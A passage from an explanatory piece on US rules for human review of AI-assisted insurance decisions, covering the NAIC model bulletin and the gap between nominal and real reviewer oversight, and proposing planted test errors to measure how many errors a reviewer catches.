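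The law is more specific about what the professional must consider than about how well they must do it. It sets no minimum time per case, no limit on how many denials a doctor may sign in a day, and no minimum catch rate for reviewers. The periodic performance reviews it requires of health plans cover their software, not the doctor.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of US state insurance regulators, adopted a broader model bulletin on AI in December 2023, covering all types of insurance. About half of the states have since issued it. Regulators expect insurers to have a written programme for managing their AI systems, including testing, documentation and internal audits, and to be able to show it to them. The bulletin does not require a person to make every decision, but the extent of human involvement in the final decision is one of several factors that determine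 how strict an insurer's controls should be.

Because of that factor, an insurer that counts every signature as human involvement may conclude that it needs only weaker controls on the software, even though a signer who never opens the file catches almost nothing. The bulletin gives no guidance on how to tell a real review from a nominal one.

An insurer could measure the difference itself by planting 100 known errors among a reviewer's ordinary files over several months and removing them before any decision takes effect. If the reviewer caught 80, the true catch rate would probably be between about 71% and 87%. The planted files should include some that every automated check has passed, since only the reviewer can still catch those errors.
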